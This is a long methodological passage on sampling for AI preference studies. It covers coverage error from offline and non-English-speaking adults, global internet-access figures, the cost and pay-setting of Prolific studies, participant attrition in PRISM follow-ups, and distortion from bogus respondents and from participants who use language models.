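Benchmark questions can show that a sample differs from the public, but not how much of the difference comes from people who could never have joined. Adults without internet access cannot join an online panel, and adults who don't read English cannot take part in a study written in English. The resulting coverage error depends on how many people are excluded and how much they differ from those who could join.

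### The coverage formula

Let $c$ be the share of the target population that the panel can reach, $\bar{Y}_c$ the average answer among those people, and $\bar{Y}_u$ the average among the rest. The true average for the whole population is:

$$\bar{Y}=c\,\bar{Y}_c+(1-c)\,\bar{Y}_u$$

A panel that reaches only the covered people estimates $\bar{Y}_c$. Subtracting the true average from this gives the bias:

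$$\text{bias}=(1-c)\,(\bar{Y}_c-\bar{Y}_u)$$

Suppose a panel can reach 30% of a country's adults. Of these, 60% prefer response A to response B, compared with 40% of the other adults. The panel's results show 60% support for A, but the true figure is 46% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40%). The panel therefore overstates support for A by 14 percentage points (0.7 × 20) and shows a majority for A when most adults prefer B.

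If the people the panel cannot reach have the same preferences as those it can, the bias is zero no matter how many are missing. The formula assumes that the participants perfectly represent everyone the panel can reach. In practice, selection bias adds to the error or partly cancels it.

The coverage formula is easier to use here than Meng's identity because international statistics give a rough figure for the missing share, so only the difference in preferences is unknown.

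### Who is offline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates internet use every year. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, are online and 2 billion are offline.

| Group | Share using the internet in 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 32% |
| Men | 79% |
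| Women | 74% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
| All other ages | 74% |

The gap between rich and poor countries is much wider than the others, but the global averages for women and rural residents hide large gaps within poor countries. ITU (2025) reported that only 14% of rural residents in low-income countries were online, about a third of the urban rate. The World Bank's *Internet Access* gives about 30% for men in low-income economies and less than 20% for women. Both figures appear to come from earlier estimates than those in the table, so the ratios are safer to use than the levels.

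The GSMA, which represents the mobile industry, reports that more than 3.4 billion people don't use mobile internet, over a billion more than ITU counts as offline (GSMA, 2026). Part of the difference is that ITU counts people who use only a computer as online. Shared phones probably explain much of the rest. Newsbeast's *Mobile internet*, a summary of the GSMA's 2026 findings, says that 59% of the world's population use mobile internet on their own device, and another 8%, about 650 million people, use it only on shared or borrowed devices. The GSMA's published shares add up to 100% only if it counts that 8% as not using mobile internet.

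Lack of coverage explains little of the gap in mobile internet use. About 3.1 billion people have mobile broadband coverage but don't use it, while only about 270 million have no coverage. Nairametrics' *Nigeria accounts for 140 million mobile internet usage gap, GSMA says* (2026) places 710 million of these non-users in India, 200 million in China, and 140 million each in Pakistan and Nigeria. Across Africa, networks covered 92% of the population at the end of 2025, but only 28% used mobile internet on their own device, according to EconoTimes' *Africa’s Mobile Internet Use Trails Coverage by 64%, GSMA Says* (2026).

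The price of a phone is the most common barrier. An entry-level smartphone costs the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries an average of 44% of a month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to Nairametrics' *GSMA warns rising smartphone costs could deepen Nigeria’s mobile internet gap* (2026).

These totals include children, whom an adult panel would exclude anyway. Newsbeast reports that 70% of the people who have coverage but don't use it lack a device of their own. Among adults who don't use mobile internet, only about a third lack one. Researchers studying adults should look for adult figures, since a headline total in the billions overstates how many adults are missing.

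Women are less likely than men to be online in most poor countries. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports that 810 million women and 595 million men in low- and middle-income countries do not use mobile internet. TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* puts the shares who do at 65% of women and 74% of men. The GSMA divides the difference by the men's share, so it describes women as 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet. The gap is 26% in Sub-Saharan Africa, and ITWeb puts it at 34% in the region's rural areas. If half the men in a rural district use mobile internet, a 34% gap means that about a third of the women do.

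A quota for women doesn't solve this problem, because the panel can fill it only with women who are online. Suppose support for response A is 20 points lower among offline people than among online people of the same sex. At the offline shares for low- and middle-income countries, an online panel would overstate support by 5.2 points among men (0.26 × 20) and by 7.0 points among women (0.35 × 20). The comparison between men and women would also be off by nearly 2 points.

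### From a connection to a place on a panel

In the countries the GSMA surveyed, 83% of mobile internet users go online every day, but many do only one or two things there. Women use fewer services than men, and rural residents use fewer than city dwellers. Someone who uses a phone only for messages is unlikely to come across a research marketplace, and has had less practice with the forms and sliders that rating tasks use.

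ITU reports that a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income in the typical least developed country, compared with 1.2% in the typical country worldwide. Comparing two short texts uses little data, but a video identity check, such as those Prolific has introduced, uses more. Sharing a phone may be another obstacle, because a platform that monitors members' devices, as CloudResearch does, might mistake a family with one phone for one person with several accounts.

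Some tasks then exclude people who have only a phone. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) describes mobile as often the only way to get online in low- and middle-income countries, where it made up 84% of broadband connections in 2024. Because one person can have both kinds of connection, this figure doesn't show how many people lack a computer. Still, a study like PRISM, which ran only on laptops and desktops, excludes a large part of these countries' online population. Researchers can remove this barrier themselves by designing the task for a small screen, for example by placing two short answers one above the other.

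A platform can also exclude people who are online and speak English because it does not serve their country. An engineer in Mumbai, for example, cannot join Prolific until it opens in India. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues set up 33 country-specific studies, one for each country outside Britain and the United States with more than one eligible person on Prolific. They set quotas intended to give world regions similar numbers of participants, which kept the countries with the most active members from taking most of the places. However, a region's places could go only to people in countries that Prolific already served.

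The platform must also be able to pay its members, and someone without a bank account or a payment service it supports can't collect the money. Many of these people are probably already missing for other reasons, since poverty makes people less likely to have either a smartphone or a bank account.

### English as a condition of taking part

PRISM asked participants to discuss issues that divided their own community, culture or country, but they had to do so in English. A Mexican participant could raise a Mexican dispute only if she could argue about it in English, which most Mexicans don't speak fluently.

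Prolific also requires participants in its representative samples to be fluent in the country's language, which is English in both countries where it offers these samples. The census figures behind the quotas include residents who aren't fluent, so an American who speaks only Spanish is counted when the quotas are set but cannot take part. This may be one reason why the two American Prolific samples in the previous section had so few Hispanic participants, although the lack of a Hispanic quota is probably another.

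Where English is a second language, people often learn it at school or for work, so an English requirement tends to favour educated, well-off people in cities. The effect on a sample can be large. If 20% of a country's adults are graduates, and half of the graduates but only 5% of other adults read English fluently, then graduates make up about 71% of the adults who read English fluently.

| | Share of adults | Read English fluently | Share of all adults who qualify | Share of those who qualify |
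|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 20% | 50% | 10% | 71% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 5% | 4% | 29% |

Only 14% of adults qualify for the study, and most of them are graduates. Quotas on age and sex would barely change the share of graduates. An education quota could bring it back down to 20% of the sample, but the non-graduates would all come from the one in twenty who read English. Those people might work in hotels or call centres, or spend their evenings on American websites, and they may expect different things from a chatbot than other non-graduates do.

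Reading is a further obstacle, in any language. PRISM's models were told to keep each response to 50 words, partly so that participants wouldn't tire. Even so, a participant had up to 200 words to read at the start of a conversation, when four models answered, and up to 100 more at each later turn. Six conversations of the average length, 3.4 turns, contain up to about 2,600 words of model responses. Participants also had to write their own prompts, describe their values and comment on each conversation. Their comments averaged 29 words.

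The GSMA lists literacy and digital skills among the main barriers to mobile internet use, so an online panel lacks many people who struggle to read. Some weak readers will still join. They may pick the shorter of two answers because it is easier to finish, and that choice will enter the dataset as a judgement about quality.

### Nigeria as a worked example

English is Nigeria's official language, so an English requirement should exclude fewer people there than in a country where few schools teach it. The earlier exclusions are still severe. Nairametrics reports these results from the GSMA's 2025 survey of Nigerian adults:

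| | Urban adults | Rural adults |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of mobile internet | 97% | 86% |
| Own a handset that can go online | 79% | 51% |
| Use mobile internet | 66% | 33% |

Multiplying the three rural figures gives about 14%, less than half of the 33% who use mobile internet. The product is too low because each figure is a share of all rural adults, and the people who use mobile internet are mostly the same people who own a handset. To multiply in stages, a researcher needs the share of handset owners who use mobile internet. If every user owns a handset, this is 65% in rural areas (33 ÷ 51) and 84% in urban ones (66 ÷ 79).

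Internet access also changes the mix of people a panel can reach. If Nigeria's adults were split evenly between urban and rural areas, about half of them would use mobile internet, and two-thirds of those users would live in urban areas. Even a sample that perfectly represented Nigerian internet users would therefore have too few rural people.

For PRISM the chain ended at the platform. Everyone in its African sampling frame lived in South Africa, so no Nigerian resident was eligible. A researcher using a panel that does cover Nigeria would next have to allow for English. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of rural adults can read a chatbot's answers in English. This need not halve the reachable group from 33% to 16.5%. If a share $a$ of adults meets one condition and a share $b$ meets another, the share that meets both lies within these limits:

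$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\leq\;\text{share meeting both}\;\leq\;\min(a,b)$$

In this example the limits are 0% and 33%. Schooling makes people more likely both to read English and to go online, so the true figure is probably much closer to 33% than to 0%. Multiplying the shares of people who are online, have a bank account and read English usually overstates the number of people lost, because it treats the three obstacles as unrelated when the same person, such as a farmer, can face all of them.

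When the same people fail several conditions at once, the group left outside the panel is also poorer, more rural and less educated than it would be if the obstacles were distributed at random. The formula's other term, the difference in preferences, may therefore be larger. To find the reachable share, researchers need to survey the same people about all the conditions.

### How much the missing people could change a result

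Statistics on internet use measure how many people are offline, but not what those people would want from a chatbot. Researchers can still calculate how much they could change the overall result. Suppose 60% of people online prefer response A. Support in the whole population is lowest if nobody offline prefers A and highest if everyone offline does.

| Population | Online | Bias if offline support for A is 20 points lower | Possible support for A in the whole population |
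|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% | 1.4 points | 56% to 63% |
| World | 76% | 4.8 points | 46% to 70% |
| Low-income countries | 32% | 13.6 points | 19% to 87% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the table shows why experience with online surveys in rich countries is an unreliable guide to online surveys in low-income countries. In high-income countries, offline people couldn't overturn a 60% majority for A among people online even if they all preferred B. Worldwide, they would overturn it only if fewer than about 18% of them preferred A. In low-income countries, they would overturn it if fewer than 45% of them preferred A, and a gap of that size between two groups is fairly ordinary. These calculations assume a panel can reach everyone online, so they understate the uncertainty for a real panel. They also use ITU's shares for all ages, which may differ from the shares for adults.

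Offline people may still differ from online people of the same age, education and income. If these characteristics account for half of the 20-point difference in the opening example, adjusting for them perfectly would reduce the bias from 14 points to 7. In the decomposition by Pauketat and colleagues, demographics explained little of the gap in moral concern between the Prolific and Ipsos samples, which is a reason not to assume that they will account for all of the difference between offline and online people. But both samples came from online panels, so the finding doesn't show how much offline people differ.

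Testing directly whether leaving out offline people changes the results requires a survey that includes them. Pew gives tablets to members of its American Trends Panel who lack internet access. Researchers could show all the panel's members the same pairs of chatbot responses, then remove those who had been offline, reweight the rest and see how much each result changed. If a result barely changed, an online sample would have been good enough for that question. Estimates for the offline group itself would have limited precision. If 7% of 5,000 respondents had been offline, that group would have 350 people and a margin of error of about 5 points.

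Comparing people who speak English with those who don't is harder. If English speakers read the original responses and everyone else reads a translation, any difference between the groups could come from the wording, the people, or both. Researchers can avoid this by showing everyone, including English speakers, the version in the local language and recording who could have taken part in English.

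### Ways to reach offline people

Survey organisations have several ways to include people who would never join an online panel by themselves.

| Method | People it adds | People it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lending a phone or tablet | Offline people who can read and are willing to learn the task | Weak readers, and people beyond a network |
| Telephone interviews | People with a phone but no internet | People without a phone |
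| Face-to-face interviews | People without a phone, and people who cannot read | People whom interviewers cannot reach, and those who refuse |
| Interviewers who speak local languages | People who don't speak English | Speakers of languages the team does not cover |

Lending people devices only partly solves the problem. About two-thirds of adults who don't use mobile internet already have a device of their own, so many of them would also need someone to show them how to take part. And after a year of answering surveys on a borrowed tablet, a member who joined offline has become an internet user, so her answers may no longer resemble those of people who have never been online. Researchers could record her preferences in the first few weeks and check later whether they had changed.

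Telephone interviews can reach many more people in poor countries than online panels can. ITU estimates that 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, while only 32% of the population use the internet. But comparing two chatbot answers by phone is difficult because the listener has to remember both. At about 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, reading out two 50-word answers takes 40 seconds. Two 300-word answers would take four minutes, and few people would remember the first clearly by the end of the second. Telephone studies therefore suit short answers, or direct questions such as whether a chatbot should refuse a certain request.

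Face-to-face interviewers can visit randomly chosen addresses and pick one adult at random in each household, so the sample doesn't fill up with whoever answers the door. They can show participants pairs of AI responses stored on a tablet, so the interview needs no internet connection. For people who can't read, recordings are better than having the interviewer read aloud, because every participant hears the same tone. The method doesn't reproduce a live conversation with a chatbot, and interviewers cost much more than an online panel.

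An interviewer can also affect the answers, because some people will choose the more polite or respectable response if a stranger is watching. If all the online participants answer alone and all the offline participants answer an interviewer, researchers can't tell whether the two groups differ in their preferences or only in how they were asked. Researchers can measure the interviewer's effect by randomly assigning some online participants to be interviewed.

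A modest number of interviews can remove a large error. Return to the country where a panel reaches 30% of adults, and suppose researchers interview a random sample of 200 people from the other 70%. They combine the two groups in their population proportions:

$$0.3\times60\%+0.7\times40\%=46\%$$

If the online group were a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error for the combined figure would be about 4.8 points, nearly all of it from the 200 interviews. The online sample alone would have a smaller margin of about 3 points, but its estimate would be wrong by 14 points.

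### Whether people who don't use chatbots need a say

A developer might reasonably doubt that these interviews are worth the effort. People who have never used a chatbot have little basis for choosing between a brisk answer and a chatty one, and a week of use might change their minds. In the GSMA's Nigerian survey, 14% of rural adults were not aware of mobile internet. If asked to compare two chatbot responses, some of them would probably guess what the interviewer wanted to hear. A company that wants to know how long its answers should be will learn more from its users.

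The argument is much weaker for behaviour that affects people outside the conversation. An offline farmer can feel the effects of AI if a loan officer uses a chatbot to assess her application or a nurse uses one to interpret her symptoms. Even if she has never used a chatbot, she can have a view on whether one should reveal her medical history, or how sure it should be before advising a lender to turn her down. The GSMA's director general, Vivek Badrinath, said at the launch of its 2026 report that "AI is meaningless if people cannot get online in the first place". That may be true of the benefits of using AI directly, but not of these effects.

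Another argument for including non-users is that many will become users, although at the 2025 rate most would still be non-users in 2030. According to Newsbeast, about 160 million people started using mobile internet on their own device in 2025, and low- and middle-income countries accounted for nearly 90% of the growth. That is about 5% of the people the GSMA counts as not using mobile internet, and fewer than the 190 million who started in 2024. Nairametrics reports that demand from AI data centres is raising the price of memory chips, and therefore of cheap phones, which could slow growth further.

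Researchers have good reason to survey people who are close to getting online, such as those who own a suitable phone but don't yet use it for the internet, because they may use AI later. For people further from getting online, the better reason is that AI may affect them even if they don't use it. Researchers could therefore ask only people who have used a chatbot about tone and length, and ask everyone, in their own language, about privacy, refusals and advice that affects someone else.

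## Setting pay, task length and budget

A study's budget limits how much researchers can do to include the people a panel misses. It determines how many participants they can recruit, where they recruit them and how long each one can spend on the task. The pay rate also influences who takes part.

### The cost of one completed response

On a research marketplace, researchers choose how much to pay participants, and the platform adds a fee. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists the fee as a third of participants' pay for universities and non-profits, and 42.857% for companies. Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 ($8) an hour and recommends £9 ($12) or more. MobLab, a smaller marketplace, has the same $8 minimum but recommends $10, according to its *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated*.

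At Prolific's current fees, the PRISM study by Kirk and colleagues, with its 70-minute task at £9 an hour, would cost:

| | University or non-profit | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 70 minutes | £10.50 | £10.50 |
| Platform fee | £3.50 | £4.50 |
| Cost per participant | £14.00 | £15.00 |
| Pay for 1,500 participants | £15,750 | £15,750 |
| Total for 1,500 participants | £21,000 | £22,500 |

Prolific may also charge VAT, but only on its fee. It charged extra for representative samples when it launched them, as Cho announced in *Representative Samples Tool is Officially Live!* (2019), but it no longer does.

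Screening can add much more to the cost. Researchers can filter on members' stored profiles for free, but they have to ask in the study about any characteristic that Prolific doesn't record. Prolific requires them to pay at least £0.10 to each person they turn away. If one person in ten qualifies, screening adds about £1.20 to the cost of each participant, assuming the university fee applies to these payments too. If one in a hundred qualifies, screening adds £13.20 and nearly doubles the cost of a PRISM-length response.

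Tests of understanding are cheap by comparison, but they can exclude a lot of people. In one experiment in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, 2,287 people failed the comprehension questions and the researchers analysed data from 3,761 who passed. Paying £0.10, plus the fee, for each person who failed would add only about 8p to the cost of each person kept. In another of the paper's experiments, 82% of participants reached the same standard, and restricting the sample to them did not change its demographic makeup, though the people who fail may still want different things from a chatbot.

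Prolific doesn't charge for participants who leave early or run out of time, but researchers pay for complete responses that they later decide not to use. If each of the 386 approved American participants in PRISM cost £14, the total would come to about £23.50 for each of the 230 left after rebalancing.

Tasks that overrun are another common problem. Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time participants actually take. Suppose researchers expect a task to last 45 minutes and offer £6.75, which is £9 an hour. If the median turns out to be 70 minutes, they are paying £5.79 an hour, below the minimum. Restoring the planned rate would raise the pay bill by 56%, so timing the task on a few dozen people first is worthwhile.

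### Prices on other panels

Survey panels often charge per completed questionnaire. Pollfish's *Evolving Pricing to Better Support Your Research Needs* advertises responses from $0.95 each, or from $5,000 for a project that the company runs. At Prolific's recommended pay and university fee, $0.95 buys about three and a half minutes of a participant's time, so the lowest advertised price is a poor guide to the cost of an hour-long chatbot session.

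Pauketat roughly estimated that Ipsos cost 40% to 50% more than Prolific for a survey like AIMS and took about twice as long. At the midpoint of that range, a budget for 1,000 Prolific participants would cover about 690 from Ipsos. The margin of error for an evenly split preference would rise from 3.1 to 3.7 points. That 0.6-point increase is small compared with the 9-point gap between the two AIMS samples on banning sentient AI, although nobody knows which sample was more accurate.

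Probability-based panels usually price each project separately, so researchers need to ask for a quote. The cost per person is likely to be considerably higher, because random recruitment and loaned devices are expensive.

### How many ratings to ask of each person

At £9 an hour plus the university fee, a minute of a participant's time costs 20p. PRISM's £21,000 would therefore buy 105,000 minutes, which researchers could divide among a few people or many.

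Every new participant needs time to read the instructions and answer questions about their background. Once they have done this, further ratings are cheap, but ratings from the same person tend to resemble each other. Let $a$ be the minutes of preparation, $b$ the minutes each rating takes, and $r$ the correlation between two ratings by the same person. For estimating an average preference, the most efficient number of ratings per person is:

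$$m=\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\times\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

If each person needs 15 minutes of preparation and one minute per rating, and ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the best number of ratings per person is about six. The last column of this table shows how many people would be needed for the same precision if each gave only one rating.

| Ratings per person | Task length | People for £21,000 | Equivalent number of single ratings |
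|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 minutes | 6,560 | 6,560 |
| 6 | 21 minutes | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 30 minutes | 3,500 | 10,100 |
| 55 | 70 minutes | 1,500 | 4,800 |

On these assumptions, the 70-minute task is the worst choice for measuring one national average, but PRISM's conversations and detailed profiles would not fit into 21 minutes. Researchers who only want to know which of two styles people prefer should keep the task short.

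### How pay selects participants

A person's reservation wage is the lowest pay rate at which they will do a job. It tends to be higher for people who earn more or have little free time. Aksoy and Nevo (2025) studied reservation wages on Prolific, and a summary on the company's website reports that pay significantly affected who took part.

Suppose half of a panel's members work full time and half are students or looking for work. At £6 an hour, 15% of the full-time workers and 60% of the others would accept a study. Raising pay to £12 would increase those figures to 40% and 80%, and the workers' share of those willing to take part would rise from a fifth to a third. If 50% of workers and 70% of the others prefer a direct answer, the study's estimate of that preference would fall from 66% to 63%, closer to the panel's true figure of 60%.

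First-come, first-served recruitment could undo that improvement, so researchers who raise the pay should also release places slowly or set quotas on employment.

Low pay may help explain who worked on Mechanical Turk. Snowberg and Yariv's *Testing the Waters* compared the site's American workers with a representative sample. Of the workers, 32% had incomes below $20,000, compared with 17% of the representative sample. Only 2% were retired, compared with 18%, so free time alone was evidently not enough to bring people to the site.

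Experiments show more clearly how pay affects effort than how it affects a sample's makeup. *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* randomly assigned 225 Prolific participants to conditions that paid between $7.25 and $14.50 an hour for a task of about 30 minutes. Higher pay reduced dropout and was associated with more accurate work. Explaining to participants how dropout harms research made no difference.

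Krawczyk (2011), in *What brings your subjects to the lab?*, varied the invitations to join a university's pool of experiment participants. Invitations that stressed money drew more sign-ups than those that stressed other benefits, and the effect was similar for men and women and across fields of study. Higher pay therefore need not change a sample's demographics. But the experiment varied the message rather than the pay, and incomes vary less among students than across a country.

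Long tasks also affect who takes part. Someone who can spare ten minutes on a bus or between childcare duties may never have 70 minutes free, however good the rate. Splitting the task into short sessions would let some of these people take part, though they might not come back for the later ones.

### Equal pay or local pay

The same pay is worth much more in some countries than in others. A $12 payment equals one hour's earnings for someone who makes $12 an hour and six hours' earnings for someone who makes $2 an hour. A study offering that amount might attract engineers and teachers in the poorer country but mainly students and part-time workers in the richer one. A difference between the two countries' ratings could then come from differences in who joined.

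The best statistical argument for adjusting pay to local wages is that an offer worth the same fraction of typical earnings everywhere should appeal to more similar groups across countries. Adjusting pay also lets a fixed budget cover more people in poorer countries. Some ethics committees also worry that people may feel unable to refuse very high pay, and Prolific notes that some universities cap hourly rates for this reason.

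The argument for paying participants in different countries equally is that they do the same work. A rating from Johannesburg is as useful to a developer as one from London, and the developer may earn the same from the product it improves. Paying a participant in Johannesburg less because she has fewer alternatives takes advantage of her. Setting local rates also means deciding whose wages to use, and a national average is a poor guide in a country with very unequal incomes.

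Two studies suggest that participants may not behave alike under either policy. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) offered Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India the same piece rates for labelling images, starting at 10 cents and falling to 2. The money went further in India, yet more of the Indian workers dropped out. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* reports that money's advantage over psychological incentives is greater in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. One of its experiments paid people in both countries the same $1.00 base rate but recruited them on different platforms.

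Prolific's pricing page gives a single minimum rate, with no lower rate for poorer countries, so researchers using Prolific can adjust for local wages mainly by paying more in rich countries. Equal pay at or above the recommended rate is easier to defend. Researchers can test how pay affects the sample by running a pilot in each country and randomly offering participants one of two rates. If the higher rate brings in people with different preferences, pay is influencing the results.

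### People who do not come back

Some studies need people to take part twice, for example to measure their attitudes before they rate anything. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 3,187 Americans on Prolific about AI, using a sample matched on age, sex and ethnicity. A week later they invited all of them to an apparently unrelated task, checking figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The survey paid £0.75 and the task £1.95. Of those invited, 1,230 (39%) completed the second stage.

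Beck and colleagues capped the task at 2,760 places, so at least 427 of the people they invited could not have taken part even if everyone had wanted to. The returners filled far fewer places than the cap allowed, and the researchers opened the task to Americans who had not done the survey. Some of the 1,957 invited people who didn't finish probably declined. Others may not have logged in that week, may have started and stopped, or may have found no places left after the newcomers joined.

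The newcomers made up 56% of the final 2,784 participants. Among returners, people who viewed AI less favourably caught more of its mistakes. The newcomers' accuracy resembled that of the returners who viewed AI more favourably. Filling out a sample with whoever is available can therefore change the results, even on a task with right answers.

Dropout also raises the cost of each finished participant. At Beck and colleagues' rates, a participant who completes both stages costs £2.70 before fees. With a 39% return rate, researchers pay for about 2.6 first-stage surveys for each participant who finishes, bringing the total to about £3.89.

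PRISM's follow-up had a much longer gap. As Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM-X*, 530 of the original 1,500 participants, or 35%, returned in September 2025, almost two years later. They received £12 an hour for 52 minutes on average. Return rates varied with where people were born:

| Place of birth | In PRISM | Returned | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 118 | 49 | 42% |
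| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | 60 | 41% |
| Britain | 292 | 114 | 39% |
| United States | 338 | 109 | 32% |
| Asia | 60 | 14 | 23% |

The number of birth countries fell from 75 to 52. The share of participants aged 18 to 24 fell from 19.8% to 14.9%, while the share aged 55 to 64 rose from 13.1% to 18.1%. If the follow-up recorded ages again, two years of ageing could explain most of the fall in the younger group, but not the rise in the older one. The share of students also fell, from 12.7% to 10.0%.

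AI enthusiasts were not overrepresented among the participants who returned. In 2023, 28% of all PRISM participants called themselves very familiar with language models, compared with 25% of those who later came back. The other 970 people did not necessarily refuse, since after two years some had probably closed their accounts or stopped using Prolific.

Among the returners, 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still represented their views, while the share using language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. This suggests that preferences can be stable even while habits change, though people whose views had changed might have been less likely to return.

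When people don't return for the second stage, researchers still have their first-stage answers, so they can recalculate the first-stage results using only the people who returned and see how much the figures change. They should also report how many people they invited, how many of those were still active, and how many started the second stage, so that readers don't assume everyone missing refused to take part.

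### A larger sample or a less biased one

A fixed budget often forces a choice between many cheap participants and fewer from a better source. If a sample of $n$ people has a bias of $B$, and a share $p$ of the population holds the preference, the typical error, combining bias and chance, is:

$$\sqrt{B^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a preference is evenly split, a sample of 5,000 people with a bias of 5 percentage points has a typical error of about 5.05 points, while a sample of 500 with a bias of 2 points has a typical error of 3.0 points. The smaller sample is more accurate, even though its random error is about three times as large.

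Buying more of the same sample barely helps. At £14 each, going from 1,500 to 5,000 participants costs another £49,000, but if the bias stays at 5 points, the typical error falls only from 5.16 to 5.05 points. A less biased source can be worth paying much more for. A panel with a bias of 2 points would give a smaller error than the 1,500 participants for the same £21,000, as long as it cost less than about £190 per person, nearly 14 times as much.

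For small groups, the larger sample can become the better choice. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of each sample, and the biases within it are the same as in the full sample. The large sample includes 500 members of the group and has a typical error of 5.5 points for them, while the small one includes 50 and has a typical error of 7.3. But bias is often worse within groups. Pew's opt-in samples were off by about 11 points on average for young adults, and its probability-based panels by 3.6. With biases of that size, the errors would be 11.2 points for the large sample and 7.9 for the small one.

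## Checking that answers come from the people recruited

Comparing samples by size and bias assumes that each participant is a real person who gave their own answers. Quotas depend on the same assumption, because panels fill them using what members report about themselves. An identity check can confirm someone's age, but not their ethnicity, politics or experience with AI, so a member with a false profile can take a place meant for someone else.

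| Problem | What happens | Likely effect on preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | The right person clicks without reading | Opinion looks more evenly divided than it is |
| Insincere answers | Someone answers only for the reward, perhaps under an invented profile | Rare views look common, and the wrong people fill quotas |
| Language-model use | The person recruited takes some answers from a chatbot | Different people's answers become more alike |
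| Automated respondents | A program completes the whole study | Some places represent nobody |

Careless ratings can create false differences between groups. Suppose 70% of attentive raters in every group prefer a direct answer to a cautious one. If 10% of raters in one group pick at random, the share choosing the direct answer falls to 68%. If 30% of raters in another group pick at random, the share falls to 64%, and that group seems to like direct answers less.

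### How insincere answers distort rare views and small groups

Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, examined more than 60,000 interviews that Pew Research Center collected from six online sources in 2019. They classed a respondent as bogus for taking the survey more than once, reporting an address outside the United States, repeatedly giving written answers that didn't fit the question, or approving of everything. Bogus respondents made up 4% to 6% of three opt-in samples and 7% of a sample from a crowdsourcing site, but only 1% of each of two panels recruited by randomly sampling addresses.

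Bogus respondents leaned towards positive answers, so their errors did not cancel out. Of these respondents, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Obamacare. Some wrote "Great product" whatever the question. Two common checks caught few of them, as 84% passed a question that told them which answer to choose and 87% passed a check for answering too fast.

A few such people barely affect a common view but can greatly inflate a rare one. If a share $b$ of the sample is insincere, a share $q$ of those people say yes, and a share $t$ of everyone else does, the survey will show:

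$$(1-b)\,t+b\,q$$

Suppose 5% of a sample is insincere and 80% of those people say yes. A view that half the public holds will appear at 51.5%, an error few readers would notice, but one that 3% hold will appear at almost 7%, more than double its true share.

The distortion is worse in groups that bogus respondents often claim to belong to. Across the six sources, 10% of all respondents said they were Hispanic, but 30% of the bogus ones did. One reason is that the survey asked about Hispanic origin in a yes-or-no question, so anyone answering at random would say yes half the time. These figures imply that about 12% of the respondents who said they were Hispanic were bogus, compared with 3% of the others. If the same 80% of bogus respondents said yes, a view that 3% of both groups really hold would appear at 12% among Hispanic people and 5% among everyone else. A researcher could easily mistake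 this gap for a cultural difference.

Young adults pose the same problem. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a 2022 test that asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share rounds to zero, but 12% of respondents under 30 said they were, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic.

In December 2023, The Economist and YouGov reported that 20% of Americans under 30 in their opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. The finding made international news, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). In January 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its probability-based panel the same question in the same words. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

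If Pew's figure is right and insincere answers caused the whole gap, at least 17.5% of the poll's under-30s answered insincerely, even if all of those people agreed with the statement. In the same poll, 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's panel. For insincere answers to explain that gap too, about a third of the young respondents must have given them. Otherwise, the poll's sincere young respondents also differed from other young Americans.

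Preference studies run the same risk when they ask about rare wishes, such as having a chatbot with no safeguards. A surprising result of this kind among young people is worth retesting on a probability-based panel before a developer acts on it.

### Participants who use a language model

When a rater asks a chatbot which of two responses is better, the chatbot's choice enters the dataset as a human preference. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Of these, 58 had used such studies to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train models. Forty-four had noticed participants using language models. Others may have been affected without noticing, since more experienced researchers were more likely to report it.

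In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a survey about drones and privacy to measure how common this was. In July and August 2025 they recruited 250 Americans with approval rates above 98% on their platform. They looked for copying and pasting that suggested AI use, and also asked participants directly.

| Platform and version of the survey | People | Suspected language-model use |
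|---|---|---|
| Prolific, standard | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, twice as long | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk, standard | 49 | 84% |
| MTurk, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 28% |

The groups are small. For random samples of this size, the 95% range would be about 2% to 19% for the standard survey on Prolific and 70% to 93% on MTurk. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but chance could explain the fall from 8% to 0% after the request not to use AI. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used a model.

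Disabling copying and pasting on MTurk seems to have greatly reduced AI use, although the researchers had to estimate AI use differently in that group. The data were still poor, because about 29% of participants gave answers such as "yes" to questions that needed a sentence, or wrote something unrelated. Participants who would have pasted a chatbot's answer were apparently unwilling to write a thoughtful one themselves. The same measure might work better on a platform with more conscientious members.

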